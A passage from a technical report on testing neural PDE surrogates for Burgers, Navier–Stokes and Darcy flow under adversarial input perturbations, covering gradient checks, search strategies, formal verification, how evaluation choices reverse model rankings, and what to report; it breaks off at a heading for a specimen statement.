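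An attack should also find more error than random perturbations of the same size. Passing this check is weak evidence of a strong attack when the input has many values. If the error rises in proportion to the perturbation, a random direction among 1,024 values typically gives about 3% of the steepest rise, and the best of 1,000 random directions gives about 10%. An attack could therefore raise the error three times as much as the best random perturbation and still miss most of the possible rise. Failing the check is more informative. In the heat-exchanger study, PGD changed the output of one surrogate less than random changes did, which suggested that its gradient was of little use. The random perturbations should include both smooth and rough fields, because many equations damp fine noise. For a training experiment on Burgers' equation, Sun drew random fields with correlation lengths from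 0.015 to 0.24, and a similar range would suit this check.

### Checking the gradient

A finite-difference check can find a wrong or incomplete gradient before the attack starts. Let L(x) be the search objective, g the gradient that the program returns at x, and h a direction of length 1. For a small step η,

[L(x + ηh) − L(x − ηh)] / 2η ≈ g · h.

Each direction takes only two solves.

In the two-input example, the stop-gradient direction at the original input is (1, 0.1), which predicts that half the squared error has a slope of 1 along δ₁. But moving δ₁ by 0.01 either way leaves the error at 0.1, so the measured slope is zero. This mismatch shows that the solver term is missing. The full gradient, (0, 0.2), predicts the slope correctly.

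One of the directions should be g divided by its length. A random direction in a large field is almost perpendicular to the gradient, so the predicted slope is tiny and rounding error can hide it. But testing only along g would miss any part of the true gradient that is perpendicular to g, so the tester should also use a few smooth random fields as directions.

Sun found such a fault when training Fourier neural operators, which have complex-valued weights. The JAX library's gradients for these weights used the opposite sign convention for the imaginary part from the one that training needed, so Sun stored the real and imaginary parts separately. The same check would find a sign error in either training or an attack.

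A surrogate that rounds its inputs can pass this check with a useless gradient of zero if η is very small, so the tester should repeat the check with η as large as a typical attack step.

### More steps and more starting points

If the error is still rising when the attack stops, the attack needs more steps. Sun's Navier–Stokes attacks took 50 steps, each about 1/32 of the budget. A search that starts at the original input therefore needs at least 32 steps to reach the edge of the budget, which leaves at most 18 to improve the perturbation there. In a test on three inputs, the error rose by another 43 on average after the search reached the edge, and ended at 255. Doubling the number of steps would show whether the published figures are still too low.

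The 2018 study of obfuscated gradients recommended allowing attacks at least several thousand steps. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, quote this advice and object that it assumes an attacker with unrestricted access to the model, which real systems rarely give. Their objection matters for security but not for measurement, since a tester normally has full access. The practical limit for a tester is solver time. At Sun's speeds, 3,000 full-gradient steps would take about half an hour for 50 Burgers inputs and six hours for a single Navier–Stokes input.

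When the error stops rising, the search may have reached only a local maximum. Restarting from random points can reveal this. In the two-input example, about 47% of starting points lead to the lower maximum of 1.9 instead of 2.1, so five random starts would all miss the higher one about 2% of the time. But if only 1% of starting points led to the largest error, five starts would miss it 95% of the time, and the tester would need about 300 for a 95% chance of finding it. Agreement among a few restarts is therefore weak evidence that the search has found the largest error. Sun's procedures start from the unperturbed input, so random restarts might find larger errors even with the full gradient.

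### Two update rules

A second optimiser can show that the first one failed even when both use the same gradient. Sun compared two kinds of update. The "add" rule is ordinary PGD, which adds each step to the current perturbation. The "replace" rule discards the current perturbation and jumps to the edge of the budget along the latest gradient:

δ ← ε g / ‖g‖.

For Burgers' equation, the replace rule reached the edge and found a large error within a few steps. The add rule was slower, especially with small steps, but it usually ended with an error nearly as large, and in a few settings slightly larger. The replace rule also did well for Darcy flow, where it chooses the whole set of flipped points afresh at each step. A tester who had tried only these two equations might reasonably have made the replace rule the default.

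The replace rule would have been a poor choice on Navier–Stokes. In the three-input probe, it ended at an average error of 85, compared with 255 for the add rule. In a second probe on two other inputs, the errors were 115 for the replace rule and 337 for the add rule. A tester who used only the replace rule would have reported about a third of the error that the add rule found.

Part of this loss came from reporting the last input instead of the best one. In the three-input probe, the error found by the replace rule fell by an average of 51 after the rule first reached the edge. Keeping the input from that moment would have given an error of about 136. Saving the best input visited takes almost no extra work, but in this probe the replace rule would still have reached only about half the add rule's error.

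### The path between two end points

Sun wanted to know why the replace rule works for one equation and fails for the other. One test follows a path between the perturbations that the two rules found. If δ_a and δ_b are the end points, both on the edge of a Euclidean budget ε, the path is

δ(s) = ε [(1 − s)δ_a + sδ_b] / ‖(1 − s)δ_a + sδ_b‖,

with s running from 0 to 1. The division keeps every point on the edge. The tester runs the surrogate and the solver at several points along the path. If the error stays high, the two end points belong to one connected region of high error. A deep dip suggests that they lie on separate peaks, at least along this path.

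For Burgers' equation, the end points had errors of 7.07 and 6.34. The lowest of 17 values along the path was 6.17, about 97% of the error at the weaker end point, so the region of high error is broad. For Navier–Stokes, only one of nine points in the three-input probe and two of nine in the other probe reached 95% of the error at the stronger end point. Sun concludes that the region of high error is narrow in this case.

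The two comparisons use different thresholds, however. Sun measured the Burgers path against its weaker end and the Navier–Stokes path against its stronger end. The weaker Burgers end point would fail the second standard, because its error is only 90% of the stronger end's. A path with no dip could also give the Navier–Stokes count. If the error rose in a straight line from 85 to 255 over nine evenly spaced points, including both ends, only the last would exceed 95% of 255. The lowest error along the path would show whether there is a dip, but Sun's summary of the probes gives it only for Burgers.

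A second test, in which Sun continued the search from the replace rule's end points, gives better support for Sun's conclusion. For Burgers, the continued searches reached 104% of the best earlier error on average, and 80% of them reached at least 95%. For Navier–Stokes, they reached 70% on average and none reached 95%, so how the search arrives at the edge matters. But those searches started at only about a third of the best error, so continuing roughly doubled it, and the two end points are probably not completely cut off from each other. With two or three inputs per probe, these results are only suggestive.

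The path test is quicker than an attack, since 17 points take 17 solves and no derivatives. It can't rule out a higher peak elsewhere, because it covers only one curve in a space with thousands of dimensions.

### Searches with different weaknesses

Restarts and update rules all depend on the same gradient, so they can all fail together, but a gradient-free search avoids this problem. If it finds a larger error within the same budget, the gradient search has failed, as PGD did on two of the four heat-exchanger surrogates. If it finds only a smaller error, the tester learns little, because gradient-free searches work poorly when there are many inputs.

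Limiting the search to a few well-chosen inputs makes it practical. For Burgers' equation, a tester could vary the strengths of ten waves, trying 200 candidates per generation. At Sun's solver speed, 100 generations would take about a minute for one starting state. The ten waves should include some with short wavelengths, because the surrogate and solver tend to disagree most on fine detail.

When the tested model has a poor gradient, perturbations can also come from an attack on another surrogate for the same equation that has a good one. If that attack was solver-referenced, the solver's solutions at the perturbed inputs already exist, and scoring the tested model takes only one run of it per input. A transferred perturbation that does better than the direct attack shows that the direct attack failed, but one that does worse may only mean that the two surrogates have different weak points.

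The tester should run several attacks and keep the largest error found for each input. Suppose one attack finds errors of 5 and 1 on two inputs, and another finds 2 and 4. Each attack has an average error of 3, but the larger errors, 5 and 4, have an average of 4.5, which is a better lower bound on the average worst-case error.

### Checklists from image recognition

The 2018 study of obfuscated gradients listed five signs that often accompany masking in image classifiers. Most carry over to surrogates, with some changes:

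| Sign in a classifier | Equivalent for a surrogate |
|---|---|
| One-step attacks do better than iterative ones | One step finds a larger error than many steps |
| Black-box attacks do better than attacks that use the model's gradient | Gradient-free or transferred attacks find larger errors |
| Unlimited attacks don't always succeed | No direct equivalent |
| Random sampling finds failures | Random perturbations do as well as the attack |
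| A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate | The error found stays flat or falls |

The third sign doesn't carry over to surrogates. It works for classifiers because an attack with no limit on its changes can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, and any accurate classifier will then disagree with the original label. But a surrogate that matches the solver everywhere has no error to find, however much the attack may change the input.

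Carlini and colleagues argued in their 2019 guide that standard attacks with default settings are not enough. Researchers tuned those settings on earlier models, and the settings may work badly on a new one. They recommend trying several substantially different attacks, tuning each one, and investigating why the attacks might fail. For a surrogate, that means looking for rounding, saturated layers, random draws and solver terms missing from the gradient.

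*Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) identifies a problem that the usual signs of masking do not reveal. Attacks on classifiers often maximise a margin, the highest wrong-class score minus the right-class score, and the gradient of one term can be much larger than that of the other. In the paper's one-dimensional example, the input starts at 0 and may move by 2 either way. The gradient of the right-class score dominates and pushes the input to +2, where the classifier is still correct, so the attack misses the error at −2.

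The attack first follows only one of the margin's two terms, alternating between them across restarts, and then follows the full margin. Six of 17 defended classifiers were affected, and the attack lowered their measured accuracy by more than 2 percentage points compared with the best earlier single attack.

The gradient of a surrogate's error is also a difference of two terms, one from the surrogate and one from the solver, so a tester could start some runs with only one term and finish them with the full gradient. Sun's Navier–Stokes results give some reason to try this, since a search that omitted part of the solver's derivative slightly outperformed one that used the full gradient at the largest budget.

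A model can mask its gradients without showing any of the five signs, although researchers came to treat their absence as proof that there was no masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) describe such a case in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. They tested Parametric Noise Injection, a defence that adds random noise inside a network and learns how much to add. Its developers had reported none of the five signs.

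In one test, Popovic and colleagues trained networks with and without the noise on attacked photographs from 100 classes. Under ordinary PGD, the network without noise was 50.9% accurate and the noisy one 60.6%. When they averaged each gradient over 25 random draws, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.5%, below that of the network without noise. They recommend adding averaged gradients to the checklist, but warn that even this may not catch every case. The result applies most directly to surrogates that draw random numbers, such as diffusion-based weather models.

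### What an upper bound would take

All these checks can only expose a failed search or raise the lower bound. An upper bound needs an argument that covers every input in the budget. Suppose that, anywhere in the budget, the error changes by at most K times the size of an input change. Then

W ≤ E(x₀) + Kε.

In the two-input example, K is 2, so the bound is 0.1 + 2 × 1 = 2.1. The attack also found 2.1, which proves that its search gap is zero.

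For a real surrogate, finding a useful K is difficult. Measuring derivatives at a few inputs isn't enough, because they may be larger elsewhere. Sun measured the largest local growth of the Burgers error at 25 inputs, and the average was about 2.4. If that value held everywhere within a budget of 1, the error norm could be at most about 2.7. The full-gradient attack found an error norm of about 0.85 on a different set of inputs. Even if proved, such a bound would leave a wide range of possible worst-case errors.

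In *Can We Formally Verify Neural PDE Surrogates?*, Baheri and Laguna Peralta (2026) tried exact verification on very small Fourier neural operators. The central layer of such a network splits a field into waves, multiplies some of them by learned weights, and recombines them. With the grid and weights fixed, all three operations are linear, so a single matrix can represent them. The program finds each column of the matrix by feeding in a field that is 1 at one position and 0 everywhere else. The only non-linear operation left is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so the whole network is piecewise linear.

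Baheri and Laguna Peralta passed this description to Z3, a program that checks whether any real numbers satisfy a set of constraints. They used it to search for an input that makes the network break a physical rule. Z3 either finds one, proves that none exists, or runs out of time.

The ten networks tested have 85 to 117 parameters and model a substance that drifts, spreads and decays on grids of 8 to 32 points. The allowed inputs are concentrations between 0 and 5, with limited jumps between neighbouring points. The first rule is that concentrations of at least 0.1 should never lead to negative ones. The second is that the average concentration should not rise by more than 0.05.

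| Networks | No negative output | No rise in the average |
|---|---|---|
| Six linear networks | 2 proofs, 4 counterexamples | 6 counterexamples |
| Four networks with ReLU | 1 counterexample, 3 time-outs | 4 counterexamples |

The two proofs took 0.1 and 2.3 seconds. They cover every allowed input, which no number of attacks could do, but they apply only to linear networks. Each ReLU either passes its input through or returns zero, so a network with 16 ReLUs has up to 65,536 combinations, and each additional ReLU doubles that maximum.

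Baheri and Laguna Peralta also ran a gradient search with ten restarts of 100 steps each. For the rule about the average, Z3 found the worst violation on seven of the ten networks, up to 1.6 times as large as the one from the gradient search. On the ReLU networks, though, the gradient search found violations of 0.58 to 0.66, compared with 0.12 to 0.64 for Z3. The gradient search also found negative outputs in all four ReLU networks, including the three for which Z3 ran out of time. It estimated its gradients by finite differences, so a better implementation might do better.

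Larger networks would need a different approach, because with 128 grid points and 32 channels the matrix would have at least 4,096 rows and columns. Baheri and Laguna Peralta suggest verifiers designed for neural networks, which may scale better than Z3. They also replaced the output of the wave layer with a constant, which gave proofs for eight larger networks, with up to 3,249 parameters, but the proofs apply only to the simplified networks. Of the four violations of the average rule found this way, three also occurred in the original networks.

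These proofs concern only physical rules. To bound the worst-case error, the verifier would also have to represent the solver. A linear solver would add only another matrix, but the solvers for Burgers' equation and Navier–Stokes multiply the flow by its own derivatives, which Z3's linear arithmetic can't represent exactly. The networks in this study also have no single correct output for a given input, because the rates of drift, spreading and decay varied during training and are not among the inputs. Even if a complete proof bounded a network's difference from a numerical solver, an upper bound on the true error would have to add the solver's own largest error within the budget.

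## How evaluation choices change which model looks more robust

Often a tester only wants to know which of two surrogates to use. A flawed test might seem good enough for that, since both surrogates face the same flaws. Writing the identity for the worst-case error once for surrogate A and once for surrogate B, and subtracting, shows when this works:

W_A − W_B = (V_A − V_B) + (gap_A − gap_B) + (s_A − s_B).

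Here V is the reported value, "gap" is the search gap, and s is the true error at the input found minus the reported value. The flaws cancel only if they are the same size for both surrogates.

### The same attack on different surrogates

For Darcy flow, Sun compared a baseline surrogate with seven versions trained further on perturbed inputs. Sun ran eight attacks on each of the eight models, using the same 20 inputs and up to 437 flips, and scored every result against the solver's output for the perturbed input. The table gives mean squared errors for four of the attacks, in units of 10⁻⁷.

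| Further training on | No attack | Fixed label | Stop-gradient | Residual | Full gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.93 | 7.38 |
| Output-change attacks | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 3.34 |
| Fixed-label attacks | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.39 | 3.07 |
| Stop-gradient attacks | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 3.17 |
| Full-gradient attacks | 0.64 | 1.41 | 1.18 | 0.74 | 2.74 |
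| Residual attacks | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 3.14 |
| Random changes, old answers | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 4.00 |
| Random changes, new answers | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 3.19 |

The surrogate trained on full-gradient attacks has the smallest error of all eight surrogates under the full-gradient attack, well under half the baseline's, but the largest under the stop-gradient attack, more than twice the baseline's. It also has the largest error under the output-change, fixed-label and all three dictionary attacks.

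The scoring is the same throughout, so the reversal comes from the search. On the baseline, the stop-gradient attack found only 7% of the error that the full-gradient attack found, compared with 43% on the surrogate trained with full gradients.

A stop-gradient attack follows the surrogate's own sensitivity, so it does well when the surrogate's errors lie in the directions to which the surrogate reacts most. A second surrogate for the two-input example shows the effect. The solver is exact and returns 10δ₁ − δ₂, and the two surrogates are

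A = 0.1 + 10δ₁ + δ₂

B = 0.1 + 11δ₁ − δ₂.

Surrogate A's error is 0.1 + 2δ₂, which reaches 2.1 within the budget. Surrogate B's error is 0.1 + δ₁, which reaches only 1.1, so B is more robust. The stop-gradient attack pushes both mainly along δ₁ and finds errors of 0.30 for A and 1.10 for B, which wrongly makes A look more robust.

Something similar may have happened with Darcy flow. In a related test, the solver's greatest sensitivity was 2.7 times the baseline's but only about 1.5 times that of a surrogate trained with full gradients, so this surrogate was more sensitive than the baseline. By the sign condition for stop-gradient steps, a more sensitive surrogate is easier to exploit with this attack.

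### Choosing the strongest attack

Carlini and colleagues warn against conclusions such as "A is more robust against attack X, and B against attack Y", especially when one attack is weak. They recommend comparing models by the strongest attack on each input. The full-gradient attack produced the highest average error in all eight Darcy surrogates, a result that favours the surrogate trained with full gradients.

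The evidence that the baseline is vulnerable is stronger than the evidence that the other surrogate is robust. As Athalye and colleagues point out, one successful attack refutes a claim of robustness, but supporting the claim requires showing that no attack can succeed. The baseline's error reaches 7.38 when measured against the solver. The other surrogate's error of 2.74 might rise under a better search, particularly because its training used the same kind of attack as the test. Athalye and colleagues also note that image classifiers trained only on attacks with a per-pixel limit gain little robustness to perturbations measured in other ways.

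Running more attacks doesn't necessarily help. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) finds that, for the top-ranked defences on a standard image benchmark, using 17 attacks instead of one changes measured robustness by no more than 1%. But *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes a defence whose claimed accuracy under attack fell from 72% to 11% under an attack designed for it. The number of attacks matters less than whether they share a weakness. Seven of Sun's eight attacks, for example, leave out the solver's derivative. A tester who ran all seven and kept the largest average error would still have ranked the surrogate trained with full gradients last, with an error of 1.54 compared with 1.05 for the baseline.

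Pooling the perturbed inputs can make the search gaps more equal. For each starting input, the tester runs every surrogate on all the perturbed inputs found by attacking any of the surrogates, and keeps each surrogate's largest error. With eight surrogates and eight attacks, that gives 64 candidates per starting input. Pooling needs no new solver runs, because the original scoring already included the solver's answers for these inputs.

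### Final error, increase and growth

The choice of summary statistic can reverse a ranking even when the attack results are the same. For Burgers' equation, Sun ran seven attacks on six surrogates with a budget of 0.5, using 50 inputs from the same distribution as the original training data. The full-gradient attack was again the strongest on every surrogate, and the table gives the mean squared errors it produced, in units of 10⁻⁶.

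| Further training on | Clean error | Final error | Increase | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 102.4 | 272.7 | 170.3 | 166% |
| Output-change attacks | 1.1 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 1,827% |
| Fixed-label attacks | 3.4 | 30.4 | 27.0 | 796% |
| Stop-gradient attacks | 2.6 | 28.7 | 26.2 | 1,013% |
| Full-gradient attacks | 6.5 | 13.8 | 7.3 | 113% |
| Random changes, new answers | 0.6 | 6.8 | 6.2 | 964% |

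The baseline's final error is 13 times that of the surrogate trained on output-change attacks. But by relative error growth, the baseline is the second most robust surrogate and the one trained on output-change attacks is the least robust. The latter's relative growth is high mainly because its clean error is so small.

Final error is the right statistic for choosing between surrogates, because it measures how wrong the answer can be and users can compare it with the error they can tolerate. The absolute increase measures how much error the perturbation adds, which helps in deciding what to improve. For the baseline, 38% of the final error was there before the attack, so better ordinary accuracy would help a good deal. For the surrogate trained on output-change attacks, the figure is only 5%. Relative growth measures how far the clean error understates the error under attack. That surrogate's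 error under attack is about 19 times its clean error.

Neither increase nor growth can show that a surrogate is accurate. A surrogate that was equally wrong everywhere would score zero on both.

Error growth also depends on how the tester calculates it. A rise of 1,827% in mean squared error is a rise of 339% in its square root. Sun divides the average increase by the average clean error, but a tester could also calculate growth for each input and then average the results. If the error rises from 0.1 to 1 on one input and from 10 to 12 on another, the first method gives 29% and the second gives 460%.

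Dividing all errors by the same constant, such as the number of grid points, leaves the ranking unchanged. Dividing by the size of the solution can change it, because two attacks usually end at inputs with different solutions. Suppose one surrogate has an error of 1.0 where the solution has size 10, and another has an error of 0.6 where the solution has size 4. The first has the larger absolute error, but the second has the larger relative error, 15% against 10%.

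### Averages, maxima and thresholds

Sun's worst result for each surrogate is the largest of its attack averages. Keeping the largest error for each input before averaging can change the order. In this table, surrogate A has the errors from the earlier example of two attacks on two inputs, and B is a second surrogate:

| Surrogate | First attack | Second attack | Largest attack average | Average of largest errors |
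|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 1 | 2, 4 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| B | 3.5, 3.5 | 3, 3 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Model B looks worse if we average each attack's results over all inputs and compare the largest averages, but model A is worse if we choose the strongest attack separately for each input. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced Auto-Attack, uses the stricter per-input rule, counting an image as a failure if any of the four attacks succeeds. Carlini and colleagues say that, in practice, the strongest single attack often comes very close to the per-input results.

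Averaging over inputs hides rare large errors. If one surrogate has errors of 3, 3 and 3 and another has errors of 1, 1 and 6, the second has the lower average but twice the maximum. The average suits routine use, where many small errors matter more than one large one, while the maximum suits uses where a single bad answer is harmful. The maximum tends to rise as the tester adds inputs, so both surrogates need the same test inputs.

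In Sun's results for 20 individual Navier–Stokes inputs, the full-gradient attack at a budget of 8 raised the mean squared error by anywhere from 0.06 to 0.51, with an average of 0.20. The ranking of the inputs by error increase also changed with the budget. One input had the second-largest increase at a budget of 8 but only the 17th-largest at 64.

Counting successes discards even more information. In the tests by Roy and colleagues on heat-exchanger surrogates, the largest change found for POD-DeepONet was 37.0%. Raising the success threshold from 30% to 40% would therefore have lowered the success rate against it to zero, but S-DeepONet would still have failed the test.

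### One budget or many

The robustness ranking of two surrogates can also reverse as the budget grows. Sun found that the increase in error roughly follows a power law, C bᵃ, where b is the budget and C and a are constants fitted to each system. If one surrogate's error increases by 2b² and another's by b, the first is more robust below a budget of 0.5 and the second above it.

*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) addresses this problem for image classifiers with a score that covers a range of budgets. The range is the same for every model in the comparison and ends at the smallest budget at which the attacks defeat all of them. The score still depends on the norm, the strength of the attacks and which models are compared. Surrogates have no such end point because their error can keep rising, so the tester has to choose the largest budget on physical grounds, such as the uncertainty in the measured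 input.

### Familiar and shifted inputs

The ranking for Burgers' equation changes again on shifted inputs, which come from a different distribution. Sun's shifted sets change the roughness, range or shape of the starting state, but not the equation or the solver. These are the results of the full-gradient attack on 50 such inputs, again in units of 10⁻⁶:

| Further training on | Clean error | Final error | Growth |
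|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 894 | 1,458 | 63% |
| Output-change attacks | 506 | 873 | 72% |
| Fixed-label attacks | 554 | 935 | 69% |
| Stop-gradient attacks | 463 | 788 | 70% |
| Full-gradient attacks | 138 | 272 | 98% |
| Random changes, new answers | 398 | 770 | 94% |

On familiar inputs, the surrogate trained on random changes with new answers did best, with half the final error of the surrogate trained on full-gradient attacks. On shifted inputs, its final error was 2.8 times that of the full-gradient surrogate. Ranking the models by error growth instead of final error almost exactly reverses the order, putting the baseline first and the full-gradient surrogate last.

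The choice of inputs can matter more than the attack. For the surrogate trained on random changes, moving from familiar to shifted inputs raised the clean error by a factor of more than 600, while the strongest attack on familiar inputs raised the error by a factor of about 11. Pooling the two kinds of input can hide this. In Sun's earlier test of a surrogate trained in the same way, an attack raised the loss almost as much as on the baseline, but 21 of the 25 inputs were shifted. On familiar inputs alone, the increase in the table above is about 1/28 of the baseline's.

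Leaving out some test sets can also make a model look more robust. Sun trained a Navier–Stokes surrogate on full-gradient attacks for six rounds, after which its clean error was lower than the original surrogate's on 91% of 402 shifted datasets. This selection left out 80 datasets with strongly negative input values, and the error improved on only two of those. Including them lowers the share to 76%, and in a broader pool of 1,442 datasets it is 70%.

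The ranking also depends on whether the surrogates are compared after the same number of passes through the training data or after the same training time. After 1,000 passes through the Burgers training data, the surrogate trained on full-gradient attacks had a lower clean error on familiar test inputs than the one trained on stop-gradient attacks (0.46% against 0.56%). After equal training time, the stop-gradient surrogate had the lower error (0.24% against 0.46%) because its passes were quicker and it completed more of them. Sun did not repeat the training with different random seeds, so these results are stronger evidence about these particular surrogates than about the training methods.

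### Rankings without an attack

Testers can also compare surrogates by their sensitivity at the original inputs, which takes less computation than an attack. Sun tried two such measures for Darcy flow. The first is the largest possible ratio of the change in the error field to a small change in the input. By this measure, the baseline was the most robust surrogate (0.0013) and the one trained on full-gradient attacks was the least robust (0.0024). The second is the length of the full gradient of half the squared error. By this measure, the surrogate trained on full-gradient attacks was the most robust, as it was under the full-gradient attack.

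The measures disagree because an error field can change a lot without growing much. Suppose the error has two components, (1, 0). Moving it sideways by 0.2 gives (1, 0.2), whose length is 1.02. Moving it outwards by 0.1 gives (1.1, 0), whose length is 1.1. The first measure is larger for the sideways move, while following the gradient leads to the outward one.

The gradient's length reliably predicts the increase found by an attack only when the budget is small. On Burgers' equation, the correlation between the two (both on logarithmic scales) was 0.997 at a budget of 0.005 but 0.60 at 0.4.

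Roy and colleagues propose a different pre-deployment diagnostic, which combines a surrogate's overall sensitivity with the number of input directions over which that sensitivity is spread. It helps predict how far changing a few inputs can move the output. But it describes only the surrogate, so it fails the perfect-surrogate test.

### When reference error can reverse a comparison

Suppose the attacks on surrogates A and B end at inputs x_A and x_B, and A has the larger reported error, V_A > V_B. Let E_A and E_B be the true errors at those inputs, and ρ the reference error. By the triangle inequality,

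E_A ≥ V_A − ρ(x_A) and E_B ≤ V_B + ρ(x_B).

Subtracting gives

E_A − E_B ≥ (V_A − V_B) − [ρ(x_A) + ρ(x_B)].

The two surrogates can therefore change places only if

V_A − V_B ≤ ρ(x_A) + ρ(x_B).

Suppose model A has a reported error of 0.050 and model B has 0.044, with reference errors of at most 0.004 and 0.003. The reported errors differ by 0.006, but the reference errors could add up to 0.007. The true errors could be 0.046 for A and 0.047 for B, so the order is uncertain. Now suppose a finer solve at each input gives 0.049 and 0.045, with reference errors of at most 0.001 each. The difference of 0.004 is more than the 0.002 that the reference errors could add up to, so A's true error at its attacked input must be larger than B's at its own.

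Error in the reference solution can reverse the ranking of two surrogates, even when both are tested at the same input. If the true solution is 0 and the reference solver returns 1, a surrogate that returns −0.5 has a reported error of 1.5 and a true error of 0.5. A surrogate that returns 1.2 has a reported error of 0.2 and a true error of 1.2. The second surrogate looks more accurate because its error is close to the solver's.

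The condition also applies to root-mean-square errors over a whole test set, if the reference error is averaged in the same way. On familiar Burgers inputs, the two best surrogates have root-mean-square errors of 0.0026 and 0.0037 under the full-gradient attack. The solver's errors on the two sets of attacked inputs would have to add up to at least 0.0011 to reverse their order. On shifted inputs, they would have to add up to at least about 0.011, so that ranking is much safer.

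For Darcy flow, five of the eight surrogates have mean squared errors between 3.07 × 10⁻⁷ and 3.34 × 10⁻⁷ under the full-gradient attack. Their root-mean-square errors differ by at most 0.000024. A solver error of half that size on each set of inputs, about 5% of the baseline's clean error, could reverse the order of even the highest and lowest. Sun does not estimate the solver's error, so the order within this group remains uncertain.

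The condition compares only the errors that the attacks found. Even with an exact reference, B's worst-case error could be larger than A's if the attack on B fell further short of the worst case than the attack on A did.

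## What to report with a robustness result

A sentence such as "the error under attack was 0.7" is hard to interpret on its own, because the figure for the same surrogate varies with the search, the reference and how the tester calculates error. Readers need to know these choices to judge whether the figure is likely to be too high or too low. The tester already has most of these settings on file.

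### What to disclose, and why

A report should state the search objective and the scoring objective in separate sentences, because a poor search can only miss errors, while poor scoring can also show errors that the model did not make. The report should give the full formula for the scoring objective, including whether the error is squared and what the tester divides it by.

The tester should name the reference solver and give its grid, time step, iterative tolerance and numerical precision. The tester should also say whether the same solver produced the training data, since a surrogate can reproduce that solver's errors. The report should include an estimate of the reference error from refined solves at the attacked inputs, where the error may be much larger than at the original ones.

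To describe the gradient, a report needs to list every path by which the input affects the score and say whether the search keeps, blocks or approximates each derivative. A label such as "stop-gradient" isn't enough because it doesn't identify which paths are blocked. In Sun's Navier–Stokes tests, a search that blocks only the target's derivative still differentiates the solver through the surrogate's nine computed input fields, and takes at least 4.1 seconds per step. Blocking every solver path reduces this to 1.9 seconds. The output-change attack has no reference, but it takes 3.3 seconds because it also differentiates the solver through the input fields.

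A budget needs a norm and physical units. Sun describes budgets as function norms and gives vector norms as their equivalent on a grid, but the two can differ greatly in size. For Burgers' equation, a budget of 1 in the plain Euclidean norm over 1,024 points allows a root-mean-square change of 0.03. If the norm is an integral over the domain, which has length 2, the same budget allows a root-mean-square change of 0.71. The starting states range from 0 to 1, so a change of 0.03 is small and a change of 0.71 is most of the range. The errors in the same tests are plain sums over grid points, which suggests that the budget uses the plain Euclidean norm too.

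Carlini and colleagues give another reason to state the budget, which is that a robustness claim without one is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. A failure outside the stated budget may be worth knowing about, but it doesn't contradict the claim.

The tester should also say whether the perturbed inputs could occur in practice, for example whether they respect the boundary conditions and stay within physical limits. Carlini and colleagues argue that a classifier that fails under small norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones too. That inference is less certain for surrogates, because the worst perturbation may be a fine ripple that the physical system would never produce.

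A reader needs to know the optimiser, step size, number of steps and starting points, and computing time to judge the search effort. The tester should also say whether the result comes from the best input visited or the last. Another team can then give a competing surrogate the same effort.

A robustness result should give the clean error beside the attacked error, computed on the same inputs with the same reference and formula. It should also show how much the error varies between inputs. Attacked error should be reported at several budgets, because an error that falls as the budget grows means the search failed.

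A report should explain what variation each "±" describes. Sun states that the reported spreads describe variation between inputs or repeated timings, not between separately trained networks. In the main study of *PDECheck*, a software suite for auditing learned simulators, Shikhman (2026) covers variation between both inputs and trained networks. Shikhman trains five networks per setting and calculates intervals by resampling the networks and the test states independently.

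Finally, the tester should list failed checks, crashed runs and excluded inputs. For example, PDECheck records a test that cannot run as unavailable and gives the reason, so that nobody mistakes a missing result for an error of zero.

### The direction of each omission

The table gives the likely effect of common shortcuts on the reported error, compared with the worst-case error for the stated budget.

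| Shortcut or omission | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Fixed-label or output-change search, scored with a new solve | Understates |
| Fixed-label or output-change scoring | Either; often overstates when the true solution is sensitive |
| Solver's derivative missing from the search | Understates |
| Surrogate's derivative blocked or poorly approximated | Understates |
| Few steps, one starting point or one optimiser | Understates |
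| Last input reported instead of the best | Understates |
| Scoring on a stand-in or shortened version of the surrogate | Either |
| Coarse reference, or no estimate of its error | Either |
| Scoring against the solver that produced the training data | Either; understates if the surrogate copied its errors |
| Physically impossible inputs allowed | Overstates the error for possible inputs |
| Budget without a norm or units | Either; the reader may assume a larger or smaller change |
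| Largest score from many random draws at one input | Overstates |
| Only the average over inputs reported | Understates the largest error |
| Difficult inputs or crashed runs left out | Usually understates |

Two shortcuts with opposite effects don't make a result accurate, because the effects may differ in size. The table also assumes that everything else is sound. For example, a search without the solver's derivative understates the worst case, but coarse scoring could raise the published figure above the true value.

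### Wording the claim

A tester can report that a surrogate's error is "at least" some value after scoring the surrogate against a reference at the attacked input and subtracting the reference error. If the reference error is an estimate, "at least about" is more accurate. Without an estimate, the tester can report only "the largest error found against this solver". An attack alone never justifies "the worst-case error is 5.0", because a better search might find a larger error.

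Carlini and colleagues describe a second measure of robustness, the size of the smallest perturbation that causes a failure. For a surrogate, a failure could be an error above some tolerance. Any failure found then gives an upper bound instead of a lower one. If a change of 0.3 kelvin pushes the true error past the tolerance, the smallest harmful change is at most 0.3 kelvin.

Failed attacks alone don't justify calling a surrogate "robust". A statement such as "None of these searches found an error above 0.5 K" is accurate and still useful. "Robust" requires an upper bound on the error, along with a budget and a tolerance, as in "robust to within 0.5 K for changes of up to 0.1 K". A large change in the surrogate's output doesn't justify calling it "fragile", since the true solution may have changed just as much.

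### A specimen statement

Suppose a team has tested a surrogate that predicts the temperature throughout a slice of a water tank 60 seconds ahead. With invented numbers, a complete statement could read:

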